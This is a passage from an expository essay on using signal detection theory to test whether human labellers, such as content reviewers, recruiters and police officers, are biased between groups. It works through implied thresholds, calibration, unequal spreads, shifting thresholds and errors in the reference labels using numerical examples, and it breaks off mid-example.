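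People tend to fall between the two policies. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment in which people distinguished a high tone from a low one, with four times the reward for correctly identifying the high tone. The best criterion was about -0.4. People without symptoms of anxiety or low mood averaged -0.13 and people with them averaged 0.05, so both groups adjusted too little. Psychologists call this conservatism, and it is common in healthy people. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) describes a related finding from economics, that people act as if very small probabilities were larger than they are.

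Conservatism can make reviewers look biased even if they bear no ill will towards either group, and the direction of the apparent bias depends on the measure. Suppose the reviewers in the table make half of the ideal adjustment for prevalence, using a c of 0.10 for the first group and 0.55 for the second. Anyone comparing these criteria would conclude that the reviewers favour the second group, since they need more evidence to remove its posts. Anyone comparing the implied thresholds, which are 45% and 25%, would conclude that they are harsher on the second group.

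### The dispute over equal error rates

The main argument for equal implied thresholds is that any other policy causes avoidable harm. Sam Corbett-Davies, one of the Facebook team, had already made this argument with Pierson and other colleagues in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), which considered courts deciding whom to detain before trial. Suppose preventing a violent crime has a benefit of 1, and detaining someone does harm equal to a fixed fraction of that benefit. Detaining a defendant then does more good than harm exactly when the chance of a violent crime exceeds that fraction, so the best policy is a single threshold for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also proved that the best policy with equal false-positive rates generally requires a different threshold for each race, which means releasing some higher-risk defendants while detaining lower-risk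 ones.

In the chemotherapy example, the doctor's policy misses 3 of the 7 men with cancer (43%) and 2 of the 9 women (22%). To make those rates equal, the doctor would have to treat some men whose risk is too low to justify it, or leave some women untreated whose risk is high enough. By the doctor's own valuation of the errors, either change would leave some patients worse off and none better off. If the cancer were more aggressive in women, the best threshold for women would fall and the gap in miss rates could grow. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) makes the same point about equal selection rates, using an example of diabetes screening in which anyone with a risk above 1.5% should be screened, about 85% of people overall. Screening the riskiest 85% of every racial and ethnic group instead would mean a different risk threshold for each group.

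Bakalar and colleagues also object that error rates depend on cases nobody would argue about. If the members of a group often write "Happy birthday!", their false-alarm rate will be low no matter how reviewers treat their borderline posts. A group's members could exploit a rule requiring equal miss rates by flooding the platform with obvious harassment. Reviewers would catch nearly all of it, the group's miss rate would fall, and the platform would have to be more lenient with the group's other posts to bring the rate back up.

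This objection also applies to their own method, though less strongly, because d' and t come from the same error rates. Take 1,000 posts from the first group in the table, judged at an implied threshold of 50%, and add 600 obviously harmless ones that reviewers leave up. The false-alarm rate halves, from 11% to 6%, and c rises from 0.20 to 0.39. The estimated implied threshold falls only from 50% to 46%, but it should not have changed, because the reviewers treat borderline posts as before.

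Many people find unequal error rates unfair in themselves. *Using machine bias to measure human bias* (2024) notes that organisations are often concerned that mistaken decisions fall disproportionately on one group. This was the complaint against COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. According to Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, among offenders who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly classified 44.9% of black offenders as dangerous, compared with 23.5% of white offenders. The company that sells COMPAS replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that offenders with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race.

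Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that fairness requires calibration, and argues from an imagined job market with 500 male and 500 female applicants. Because past sexism kept women from getting the experience they needed, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. A hiring committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones, whatever their gender, and would have judged any applicant the same way had their gender been different. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 are qualified (84%), and 66 women, of whom 18 are (27%). An approved man is therefore much more likely to be qualified than an approved woman, yet few people would call the committee biased against men.

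Lippert-Rasmussen adds that calibration can support strange complaints. Suppose the committee gave every man a few extra points for being male. An approved man might still be more likely to be qualified than an approved woman, so men could complain about a lack of calibration while benefiting from the bonus.

The example raises an equal problem for the implied-threshold test. The committee's d' is 2.56 and its c is 0 for both genders, so its implied thresholds equal the prevalences, 36% for men and 4% for women. By that test, the committee heavily favours women. To apply a threshold of 50% to everyone, it would have to turn away about 48% of the qualified women and 15% of the qualified men. Qualified women would then be at a disadvantage because other women had been denied experience.

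One can defend the test by looking at how the committee's decisions weigh the two kinds of error. The decisions make sense only if turning away a qualified applicant is 1.8 times as bad as hiring an unqualified one when the applicant is a man, and 24 times as bad when the applicant is a woman. Some people would accept a higher figure for women as a remedy for past discrimination, but few would pick 24. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) proves that, when each group can have its own decision rule, the best trade-offs between usefulness and fairness all use thresholds on probability, which may differ by group. An employer who wants more equal error rates can therefore choose the thresholds deliberately and see how much usefulness each choice would lose.

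Calibration and equal implied thresholds are also different, though people often defend them together. For yes-or-no labels, calibration concerns everyone who received the same label, while the implied threshold concerns only people at the borderline. *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) shows how much the two can differ, using an example adapted from another philosopher. A teacher gives an A or a B to 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students, and in both groups two thirds of the As and two thirds of the Bs are correct. But the teacher gives only 3 Buddhists an A and only 3 Muslims a B. Of the 102 Buddhists who deserved an A, 2 get one, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims who did.

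Comparing the accuracy of the grades does not reveal this, because accuracy is equal in both groups. Both signal detection tests do reveal it. Although d' is about 0.5 in each group, c is 2.3 for Buddhists and -2.3 for Muslims, and the implied thresholds are 63% and 37%. Under Loi and colleagues' principle, people who are equal in whatever justifies a difference in outcome should have equal prospects, whatever their group. If only the quality of a paper justifies its grade, students who wrote equally good papers should be equally likely to get an A, which requires equal error rates. In other settings, the principle can favour equal predictive value, or neither measure.

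When prevalence differs between groups, no procedure can meet every fairness criterion. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, show that, outside trivial cases, equal error rates are incompatible even with base rate tracking, a weaker requirement than calibration.

The argument from avoidable harm seems strongest when both kinds of error fall on the person being judged. A cancer patient suffers from unnecessary chemotherapy and from a missed cancer, so minimising the total harm is in the patient's interest. In hiring, a qualified applicant bears much of the harm from a miss, and the employer bears most of the harm from a bad hire. A common implied threshold is then efficient for the employer, so a rejected applicant has less reason to accept it. In content review, the writer of a harmless post suffers from its removal,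 and other users suffer from bullying that stays up. Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases someone must decide whose interests come first. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, another member of the team, similarly conceded, in remarks reported by ThePrint, that treating all groups the same statistically might not satisfy all users.

### Taste-based and statistical discrimination

Economists distinguish two reasons for treating groups differently. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) describe taste-based discrimination as acting as if one had a preference for bias, and giving up something of value as a result. For example, an employer loses money by turning away exceptionally good minority applicants. Statistical discrimination means using group membership to estimate something about an individual, as when an insurer charges men more because they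 have more accidents. Patty, a political scientist at Emory University, points out in a review that statistical discrimination can lead to unfair outcomes even when decision-makers are rational and don't intend to discriminate.

Equal implied thresholds rule out taste-based discrimination but allow statistical discrimination. Suppose 40% of male applicants and 10% of female applicants are capable, d' is 2 for both, and a recruiter says yes to anyone with at least a 50% chance of being capable. The recruiter's criterion t is then 1.20 for men and 2.10 for women, so evidence of 1.5 gets a man the job but not a woman. The recruiter passes the implied-threshold test but fails a comparison of criteria. An audit study, in which researchers send employers matching applications under male and female names, could also expose the difference.

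The recruiter passes the test only because their estimate of prevalence is accurate. A recruiter who believed that just 5% of the women were capable, and applied the same 50% rule, would use a c of 1.47 for women. The true prevalence would then give an implied threshold of 68%, so the test would show a higher standard for women. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Gary Becker, who introduced the idea of taste-based discrimination, also applied it to employers who act out of ignorance of a group's true abilities. By that definition, the second recruiter's error counts as taste-based discrimination even without hostility towards women.

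Some people will think it wrong to hold a woman to a higher standard because of other women's qualifications, even if the statistics are accurate. Laws often reflect this view. Corbett-Davies and Goel write that in the United States, government decisions based explicitly on race or gender are presumptively suspect. They still defend using group membership in some cases, arguing that ignoring it can also be unfair. In Broward County, Florida, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, and men with that score more than 60% of the time. A woman with a 7 was about as risky as a man with a 5. A judge who detained everyone with a 7 would detain some women who were less risky than men the judge released, which Corbett-Davies and Goel call taste-based discrimination against women.

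Their reasoning has the odd consequence that reviewers can fail a test of bias between groups they cannot identify. Reviewers who cannot see who wrote a post cannot adjust for the author's group. If the evidence is distributed in the same way among each group's violating posts, and likewise among its benign posts, they will apply the same criterion to both groups. Their implied thresholds will then differ whenever prevalence differs, and they will fail the test. They could pass only by learning who wrote each post and labeling identical posts differently. This fits poorly with the bullying example, where the reviewers' job is to decide whether each post violates a written policy.

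The appropriate comparison therefore depends on what the labeller is supposed to do. Equal criteria are probably the better standard for a grader or content reviewer, who applies a rule to the work in front of them. Equal implied thresholds make more sense for a doctor, whose patients benefit from the most accurate estimate of their risk. Hiring is harder to classify, but the recruiter in the running example is easier to judge because prevalence is the same for men and women, and women face both a higher criterion and a higher implied threshold.

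### What a lower d' for one group can mean

Both comparisons concern the threshold, but a labeller can also treat a group badly by judging its members less accurately. Suppose 20% of the applicants in each of two groups are capable, and a recruiter accepts anyone who has at least a 50% chance of being capable. If d' is 2 for the first group and 1 for the second, the recruiter accepts 62% of the capable people in the first group and only 19% in the second. The recruiter has weaker evidence about the second group, so fewer of its capable members reach the 50% threshold.

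In policing, poor evidence can hurt the innocent instead. Suppose 20% of drivers in each of two groups are carrying something illegal, and an officer searches anyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying it. If d' is 2 for one group and 1 for the other, the officer searches 28% of the innocent drivers in the first group and 62% in the second. In each of these examples, the implied threshold is the same for both groups, so comparing thresholds would show no difference between them.

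A lower d' for one group has several possible causes, and some are not the judge's fault. The group's cases may be harder to judge, for example because its members often use irony, so that an insult between friends looks like bullying. The judge may also have poorer information about the group, as when a recruiter gets detailed references for applicants from familiar universities and vague ones for everybody else. The recruiter may then be doing as well as anyone could with the files, and any unfairness would come from how the firm gathers information.

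Carelessness is a less innocent cause. Bakalar and colleagues suggest that a biased labeller might care less about making errors when judging a certain group, and rush those decisions, without leaning towards either kind of error. Such a labeller is in effect accepting a higher risk of both errors to save time. Measuring that trade-off requires a model that includes how long each decision takes, such as the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up over time until it reaches a boundary.

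A labeller may also ignore useful facts. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people from certain neighbourhoods. A bank that wanted to avoid lending to minority applicants could estimate risk from neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If people of all races defaulted equally often within each neighbourhood, the estimates would be calibrated, and the bank could apply one threshold to everybody. It would still turn down creditworthy people from minority groups because they lived in high-risk areas. An inexperienced analyst who left out the same facts by mistake could cause the same harm.

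The labels alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart, but further checks can narrow them down. If every reviewer has a lower d' for a group, hard cases or poor information are likely explanations, though a shared ignorance of the group's dialect would produce the same pattern. If only some reviewers have a lower d', the other reviewers' results show that the posts can be judged better. Checking how long reviewers spend on each decision would help reveal rushing, and giving them more information about each case would show whether they use it.

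The right remedy depends on whether reviewers apply a different threshold to a group or are less able to judge its posts accurately. Bakalar and colleagues cite evidence from psychology that people change their thresholds when given an incentive, so a firm may be able to use incentives to correct reviewers who are too strict with one group. An incentive to be more lenient would not help a group whose posts the reviewers do not understand.

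## What must be true of the labeller's evidence and threshold

Choosing between better incentives and better information requires good estimates of t and d'. The equal-variance model estimates these two unknowns for each group from two numbers, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. It therefore fits any two rates above 0 and below 100% exactly, whether or not its assumptions are true.

The recruiter who accepts 70% of the capable men and 10% of the others has an implied threshold of 28% if the evidence about both groups is equally spread out. If the evidence about the capable men were one and a half times as spread out as the evidence about the others, the same two rates would imply a threshold of 21%. The labels give only one pair of rates, and comparing the spreads takes several, so we cannot tell from them which threshold is right.

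It is just as hard to check from one pair whether each kind of case has a single bell curve and whether the threshold is fixed. Anyone who reads a difference in t as a difference in standards also assumes that the labeller perceives both groups the same way.

### Unequal spreads

An implied threshold only makes sense if stronger evidence always means a higher probability that a case is positive. With equal spreads it does, because the logarithm of the ratio between the two curves' heights at evidence x is xd' - d'²/2, which is a straight line. Now let the positive cases have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, while the negative cases keep a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The logarithm becomes

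ln(ratio) = x²/2 - (x - μ)²/(2σ²) - ln σ

The x² terms cancel only when σ is 1. Otherwise the line becomes a parabola, and the probability falls over part of the range and rises over the rest. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) proves that the probability always rises with the evidence if and only if the spreads are equal. Their test uses only equal spreads because, with unequal spreads, a threshold on evidence is not a threshold on probability.

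Suppose a recruiter judges two groups of applicants, using a threshold t of 1 for both. In each group, 30% of applicants are capable. Incapable applicants produce evidence with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Capable applicants' evidence has a mean of 2 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B. The evidence might vary more in group B because some of its capable applicants went to universities the recruiter knows well and others went to ones the recruiter has never heard of.

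| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False-alarm rate | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Hit rate | 84.1% | 74.8% |
| Estimated d' | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| Estimated c | 0 | 0.17 |
| Estimated implied threshold | 30% | 36% |
| True implied threshold | 30% | 27% |

The recruiter is slightly more lenient towards group B, in that they accept people from it with a lower chance of being capable, but the standard analysis gives the opposite result.

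In group B the probability does run backwards at the bottom of the scale. An applicant with evidence of -1.6 has a 5% chance of being capable, and one with evidence of -4 has a 22% chance, because the wider curve is higher in both tails. This hardly matters in practice, since only about 4% of group B's applicants fall below -1.6. The serious error is at the threshold itself. A bell curve that is σ times as wide is also σ times lower at the corresponding point, and the standard formula ignores this. It therefore overstates the odds at the threshold by a factor of exactly σ:

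true odds at the threshold = estimated odds / σ

In group B the estimated odds are 0.57, and dividing by 1.5 gives 0.38, which is the true 27%.

If σ is the same for both groups, both estimates are wrong by the same factor, so any difference between them is still in the right direction. A false finding of bias requires σ to differ between groups, which is possible. *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance* measured the spreads for two types of trial in a visual experiment, and the average results correspond to a σ of about 1.15 for one type and 0.90 for the other. If a labeller's true implied threshold were 50% for two groups that differed in this way, the standard analysis would give estimates of 53% and 47%.

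Unequal spreads are common in the laboratory. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, report that in tests of recognition memory, the evidence for old items is typically 25% more spread out than the evidence for new ones. Memory researchers usually explain this by saying that people learn some items better than others, but Spanton and Berry (2020), in *The unequal variance signal-detection model of recognition memory*, noted that nobody had yet verified this explanation. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, found an average σ of about 1.5 across 11 datasets in which 1,152 people said whether a faint pattern or letter was present. Equal spreads are a safer assumption when people distinguish two patterns, such as upward and downward motion, than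 when they look for something that may be absent. A reviewer searching a post for a threat seems closer to the second kind of task.

The recruiter in the running example has implied thresholds of 28% for men and 47% for women. Unequal spreads could account for the whole gap only if σ were 2.3 times as large for women as for men. Even if σ were 1.5 for women and 0.9 for men, the extremes of the averages above, the threshold would still be higher for women, at 37% compared with 31% for men. Unequal spreads are therefore unlikely to explain all of a 19-point gap, but they could explain a gap of five points.

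Unequal spreads also make d' depend on the threshold. In an example from Miyoshi and colleagues, the positive cases have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A labeller with a threshold of -1 gets a d' of 0.67, and one with the same evidence and a threshold of 1 gets 1.33. A recruiter who used the lenient threshold for men and the strict one for women would appear to be twice as good at judging women.

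More data do not help. Levi and colleagues describe earlier simulations that compared two conditions with equal sensitivity but different thresholds. When a measure's assumptions didn't match the data, the rate of false differences in sensitivity rose to 100% as the number of participants and trials grew. They recommend replacing d' with d_a, which divides the distance between the means by an average of the two spreads:

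d_a = μ / √((1 + σ²)/2)

This equals d' when σ is 1. It gives 1.18 at both thresholds in the example from Miyoshi and colleagues. However, it corrects only the measure of sensitivity, and a test for bias also has to correct the odds at the threshold.

### Easy cases mixed with hard ones

Bell curves also fit badly when a group's cases come in distinct kinds. Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that their method would estimate the implied threshold wrongly if posts were obviously violating, obviously benign or truly ambiguous. Adding obviously harmless posts is enough to distort the estimate, as in the previous section, and the distortion grows as more are added.

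Suppose reviewers have a d' of 2 and a t of 1, and 40% of a group's posts break the rules. The reviewers' implied threshold is then 40%. Now suppose the group's members also start posting birthday greetings, and the reviewers treat all other posts as before.

| Greetings per original harmless post | False-alarm rate | Estimated c | Estimated implied threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15.9% | 0 | 40% |
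| 1 | 7.9% | 0.20 | 35% |
| 9 | 1.6% | 0.57 | 29% |
| 99 | 0.2% | 0.98 | 24% |

The true implied threshold is 40% in every row. Adding one greeting for each harmless post halves the odds that a post is violating, from 2 to 3 down to 1 to 3. It also halves the share of harmless posts that lie near the threshold, which doubles the ratio of the two curves' heights there. These two changes should cancel out. But when the standard formulas are applied to the lower false-alarm rate, they give an increase of only 64% in that ratio, so the method corrects for only part of the change.

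The two usual tests for bias err in opposite directions here, with c rising and the estimated implied threshold falling. Adding obvious violations has the reverse effect. If the group doubled its violating posts by adding blatant ones that reviewers always caught, the estimated implied threshold would rise from 40% to 45%.

The simplest remedy is to leave the easy cases out, but the analyst needs a way to identify them that doesn't depend on the labels under test. Dropping the posts that reviewers got right would leave only errors. A separate panel or a machine-learning model could rate each post's difficulty. An analyst can also let d' and t vary with recorded facts about each case, such as the type of post, as Pierson and colleagues do with location in their police data. Bakalar and colleagues decided against this because the fitting is much more complex and they wanted to use the method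 for many labelling tasks. This approach also leaves fewer cases for each estimate and removes only the recorded differences in difficulty.

### Seeing a group differently

Suppose an officer searches drivers when the evidence exceeds 1, whatever their group, and d' is 2. But the officer sees every driver in one group as more threatening, which adds 0.5 to the evidence for guilty and innocent drivers alike. The officer then searches 93% of that group's guilty drivers and 31% of its innocent ones. An officer who saw the group accurately but lowered the threshold for it to 0.5 would produce the same two rates.

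No amount of such data could distinguish the two officers. If perception adds b to all the evidence about a group, the decisions depend only on t - b, so only t - b can be estimated. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* describes a moved threshold and a moved distribution as "equally valid" explanations within the theory, which defines the threshold's position only relative to the evidence.

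Psychologists have often wrongly treated any change in c as a change in the decision rule. Witt, Taylor and colleagues gave a counterexample in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* (2015), using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards than when they point inwards. They simulated ten observers who each judged 1,000 lines of 5 or 7 cm and called a line long whenever it looked longer than 6 cm. The tails changed only how long the lines looked, yet the illusion changed c but not d'. Simulating a moved threshold instead gave similar results.

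The arithmetic is easy to check. The perceived lengths have a standard deviation of 1.2 cm. If the tails add 0.8 cm to both lengths or subtract it from both, as in the paper's diagrams, d' is 1.67 either way, while c is -0.67 with outward tails and 0.67 with inward ones. (The laboratory's *Demos and Code* page lists a 2016 erratum to the paper, but this calculation does not depend on the simulation.)

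Witt and colleagues allow one exception, when the negative trials contain nothing for the illusion to act on. A perceptual bias then moves only the positive curve and changes d', so a change in c does reflect the decision rule. Judgements of people rarely meet that condition, because an officer, for example, can misread even an innocent driver's face and manner.

One of the disputed cases concerned two discs that move towards each other and seem to bounce apart if a sound plays when they meet. Researchers had found that the sound changed c but not d', and concluded that it affected decisions rather than perception. Witt and colleagues objected that the result was ambiguous. A later study, *Sensitivity and Bias in the Resolution of Stream-Bounce Stimuli*, supported the original conclusion with new evidence from an experiment in which people also had to detect a weak tone. The original conclusion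 may well have been right, but c alone could not establish it.

Other experiments have separated the two kinds of bias by adding a second task. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023), in *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, showed people a line and then asked them either to say whether it was longer than a reference line or to reproduce its length. People did not know which task was coming. The researchers biased the answers with the Müller-Lyer illusion, with unequal penalties for the two errors, or by making one kind of line more common. All three changed c, by 0.67, 1.08 and 0.79 standard deviations. Only the illusion changed the reproduced lengths, by 1.29 standard deviations, compared with -0.12 for the penalties and 0.15 for making one kind of line more common.

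In *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019) reversed the meaning of the answers. People judged whether a tilted pattern pointed up or down, sometimes relative to an imagined point on its right and sometimes relative to one on its left. A clockwise tilt is "down" on the right and "up" on the left, so someone who sees everything as tilted clockwise will switch answers, while someone who prefers saying "up" will keep the same answer. Of 32 people, 30 had a bias in what they saw and 15 had a preference for one answer.

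That method would not transfer easily to recruiters. Asking "should we reject this person?" instead of "should we hire this person?" would expose a recruiter who likes saying yes. But a recruiter who demands stronger evidence from women would reject the same women under either question, and so would one who underrates them. Linares and colleagues faced a similar objection, that people might prefer the clockwise category itself. To address it, they added a task in which people judged only whether the pattern lined up with the imagined point, and each person's bias was much the same.

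A closer equivalent of reproducing a line would be to ask recruiters how well they expect each applicant to perform, without asking for a decision, and compare their answers with actual performance. If the recruiters underestimated women by as much as their decisions suggested, perception would be the more likely explanation. However, they might adjust their estimates to justify their decisions, and the quality of an application can't be measured directly the way the length of a line can.

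The same ambiguity affects experiments on the decision to shoot. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* notes that researchers have interpreted the effect of race as a lower criterion for Black targets. Models that include response times offer another way to separate the explanations, and *Assessing underlying processes of implicit weight bias* describes their use for judgements about body weight. But Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues applied such a model to their three manipulations and concluded that its estimates alone could not show whether a bias was perceptual.

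The evidence can also differ between groups without any misperception. If one group's harmless posts contain more words that usually signal abuse, a reviewer who applies the same standard to every post will remove more of those posts. The usual convention of setting the mean of the negative cases to 0 separately for each group hides this difference.

How much it matters whether the officer's perception or standards are at fault depends on the purpose of the test. The driver is equally badly off either way, and the implied threshold is equally low. If the spreads are equal, that threshold correctly describes which drivers the officer searches. But it doesn't show that the officer knowingly accepted weaker evidence, and a police force can't use it to decide whether to change the officer's incentives or the officer's view of the group.

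### Thresholds that move

Labellers may also apply different thresholds to similar cases, because they are tired, have just made an embarrassing mistake or are comparing each applicant with the last one. Suppose the threshold varies from case to case around an average of t, following a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and independently of the evidence. The extra variation makes decisions noisier, and the standard formulas shrink both estimates:

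estimated d' = d' / √(1 + τ²)

estimated t = t / √(1 + τ²)

A labeller with a steady threshold of 1.5, a d' of 2 and a prevalence of 20% has an implied threshold of 40%. If the threshold averages 1.5 but has a standard deviation of 1, the estimate falls to 29%. A recruiter who was steady about men and erratic about women could therefore seem to hold women to a lower standard, even though the average threshold was the same for both. The 29% is accurate as the share of truly positive cases among those that fall exactly on the moving threshold, but it doesn't describe the recruiter's usual standard.

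Thresholds that move can also hide a real difference between two groups, because they shrink both groups' estimated thresholds and the gap between them. *Decision noise* (2008) applies this argument to laboratory results that seemed to contradict signal detection theory, and proposes that the results arose because people can't hold a fixed threshold.

In *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias*, people alternated between nine-minute blocks in which they tried to catch every target and blocks in which they tried to avoid false alarms. The difference in c between successive blocks had an average within-person standard deviation of 0.37, some of which must be sampling error. A threshold that varied this much would reduce d' by only about 6%. Thresholds might vary more from case to case, which comparing whole blocks cannot show.

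Averages can also hide stable differences between people. *Who Gives a Criterion Shift?* (Layher, Dixit and Miller, 2020) discusses a memory experiment in which people knew that either 70% or 30% of the items were old. On average, their answers seemed to match those percentages, a pattern psychologists had taken as a general rule of behaviour. But some people almost always gave the likelier answer, while others did not adjust at all. In their own experiments, Layher and colleagues found that how far a person adjusts is stable across sessions and types of task.

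Bias could be just as uneven. An average gap of 0.30 in c might come from ten recruiters with that gap, or from three with a gap of 1 and seven with none. A multilevel regression usually assumes that the gaps follow one bell curve, so it could pull the estimates for the three biased recruiters towards those for the seven fair ones, making the bias look milder and more widespread than it is. Plotting estimates made separately for each recruiter is a sensible check.

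### Ratings, payoffs and what they cost

Researchers usually test for equal spreads by collecting confidence ratings, since each cutoff on the rating scale gives another pair of hit and false-alarm rates. Here are the rates for the two groups of applicants in the example above, at the recruiter's actual threshold and two others.

| Cutoff | False-alarm rate, both groups | Hit rate, group A | Hit rate, group B |
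| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50.0% | 97.7% | 90.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 74.8% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The analyst converts each rate to a z-score and plots z(H) against z(F). If both distributions are normal, the points form a straight line with a slope of 1/σ. As the cutoff rises from 0 to 2, z(F) falls from 0 to -2 in both groups, while z(H) falls from 2 to 0 in group A, a slope of 1, and from 1.33 to 0 in group B, a slope of 0.67. The analyst can then multiply group B's estimated odds by 0.67, which lowers the implied threshold from 36% to the correct 27%.

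Easy cases also bend the line on this plot. When half the harmless posts are greetings, the slope falls from about 1.4 among the lenient cutoffs to about 1.2 among the strict ones, though it would take a lot of real data to show the bend clearly. Multiplying the estimated odds by the slope of the ordinary ROC curve at the labeller's own threshold is still correct, because that slope equals the ratio of the two distributions' heights at the threshold, whatever their shape. A perceptual shift doesn't show on the plot, because it moves every point along the same curve.

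An analyst with graded judgements can also avoid the curves and look at how many borderline cases are truly positive. Bakalar and colleagues do this for machine-learning models, whose scores are visible, by fitting a weighted regression to posts that score close to the threshold. This is harder with human ratings because the grades are coarse. If the cutoffs in the table marked the grades, 17% of the group B applicants graded just below the threshold would be capable, and 44% of those graded just above it. Both the true figure of 27% and the mistaken 36% fall within that range, so these grades can't distinguish between them.

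Ratings also measure the evidence only indirectly. Simulations in *Confidence is detection-like in high-dimensional spaces* (2024) produced unequal spreads in confidence even when the spreads of the evidence were equal. Whether the spreads appear equal also depends on the assumed shape of the curves. *Signal detection theory, the approach of choice* compared normal distributions with those of a rival account, Luce's choice theory. The two fitted about equally well, but the spreads came out closer to equal under choice theory.

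Estimates for individual labellers are less reliable than averages. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* tested the assumption for each person and found one listener who met it and another who clearly did not. When Miyoshi and colleagues estimated σ for the same people from confidence and from response times, the averages were close, at 1.52 and 1.43, but the two estimates for each person correlated at only 0.45 on average. Response times are still attractive where nobody collected confidence ratings, because many computer systems record them anyway.

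Another way to get more points is to make the labeller change threshold. A platform could pay reviewers a bonus for catching violations in one batch of test posts and for leaving harmless posts alone in another, or tell them that violations are common in one batch and rare in the other. The experiment with reproduced lines suggests that such changes affect decisions without affecting perception, which is what the check requires. Reviewers have to know about a change in prevalence, because people who don't know tend not to adjust their threshold.

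This is expensive, and it doesn't work for everyone. In the experiment with nine-minute blocks, the change in c between the two instructions ranged from 0.23 to 1.54. For someone who barely adjusts, the two points are so close together that sampling error would obscure the slope. Confidence ratings may suit these people better, since Layher and colleagues found that people who adjusted too little still used extreme thresholds when deciding whether to report high confidence. An employer also cannot reasonably tell recruiters to apply a deliberately bad threshold to real applicants, so the test would have to use old files with known outcomes, and recruiters may treat those differently.

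More elaborate models do not settle the matter by themselves. Levi and colleagues describe an exercise in which experts on recognition memory received data from seven experiments without knowing how the experiments had been run. In each, the organisers had changed sensitivity, the threshold, both or neither between two conditions, and the experts had to infer which. Their conclusions were highly inconsistent. For a test of bias, it therefore seems wise to report the implied thresholds under several plausible spreads, and to put little weight on a group difference whose direction depends on the spread assumed.

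## Errors and bias in the ground truth itself

Every estimate so far has treated the ground truth as correct. But it comes from an expert's rulings or a recorded outcome, and these reference labels can be wrong in three ways. They can contain random mistakes, such as a misread file. They can contain mistakes that differ in number or kind between groups. Or they can accurately record the wrong thing, such as arrests when the question is about crime.

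### Random mistakes

Random mistakes seem harmless because they favour nobody. Suppose each reference label has the same probability e of being wrong, regardless of the case's group, its true answer or the labeller's decision. The cases with a positive reference label are then a mixture of true positives, which the labeller accepts at the true hit rate H, and true negatives, which the labeller accepts at the true false-alarm rate F. The same goes for cases with a negative reference label. With prevalence p, this gives

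observed hit rate = [p(1 - e)H + (1 - p)eF] / [p(1 - e) + (1 - p)e]

observed false-alarm rate = [peH + (1 - p)(1 - e)F] / [pe + (1 - p)(1 - e)]

Suppose a labeller has a d' of 2 and a c of 0 for two groups, so that H is 84.1% and F is 15.9% in both, and the reference labels are wrong 5% of the time.

| | Prevalence 40% | Prevalence 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive reference labels per 1,000 cases | 410 | 140 |
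| Truly negative cases among them | 30 (7%) | 45 (32%) |
| Observed hit rate | 79.1% | 62.2% |
| Observed false-alarm rate | 18.2% | 16.3% |
| Observed d' | 1.72 | 1.29 |
| Observed c | 0.05 | 0.34 |

The labeller treats the groups identically, but seems to demand more evidence about the second group and to judge it less well. When positive cases are rare, mislabelling even a small share of the many negatives is enough to contaminate the positive labels. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) shows that, when errors are independent, the hit rate is correct only if the reference never labels a truly negative case positive (leaving aside trivial exceptions). A larger sample would only make the false gap of 0.29 look more certain. If prevalence were the same in both groups, the distortion would be the same too, and there would be no false gap.

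The same errors distort the implied threshold less. If the labeller really used a threshold of 20% for both groups, the estimates would be 27% and 30%. Both are too high but close together, because a case with a 20% chance of being positive has a 23% chance of a positive reference label in either group. The rest of the error comes from fitting bell curves to mixtures.

An error rate of 5% may be optimistic. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) cites expert disagreement of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in studies using satellite images. If two experts make independent mistakes at the same rate and disagree on 25% of cases, each is wrong about 15% of the time. With that much error in the reference, the observed c would be 0.11 for the first group and 0.57 for the second.

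An analyst who knows e can correct for the expert's errors by calculating the true prevalence, (observed prevalence - e)/(1 - 2e), and then solving the two equations above for H and F. This works only if the expert's mistakes are independent of the labeller's. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several such corrections in simulations where the two sets of mistakes were related, and all performed poorly.

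### An expert who shares the labeller's bias

Related mistakes by experts and labellers are a serious problem for a test of bias, because the two groups often have the same training and prejudices. Suppose 200 of 1,000 male applicants and 200 of 1,000 female applicants are capable, and 60 of the capable women have had a career break. A recruiter accepts 70% of the capable men and 10% of the incapable men. The recruiter accepts women at the same rates, but treats the 60 capable women with career breaks as incapable and so accepts only 10% of them. The firm's expert also judges those 60 women incapable, but judges everyone else correctly.

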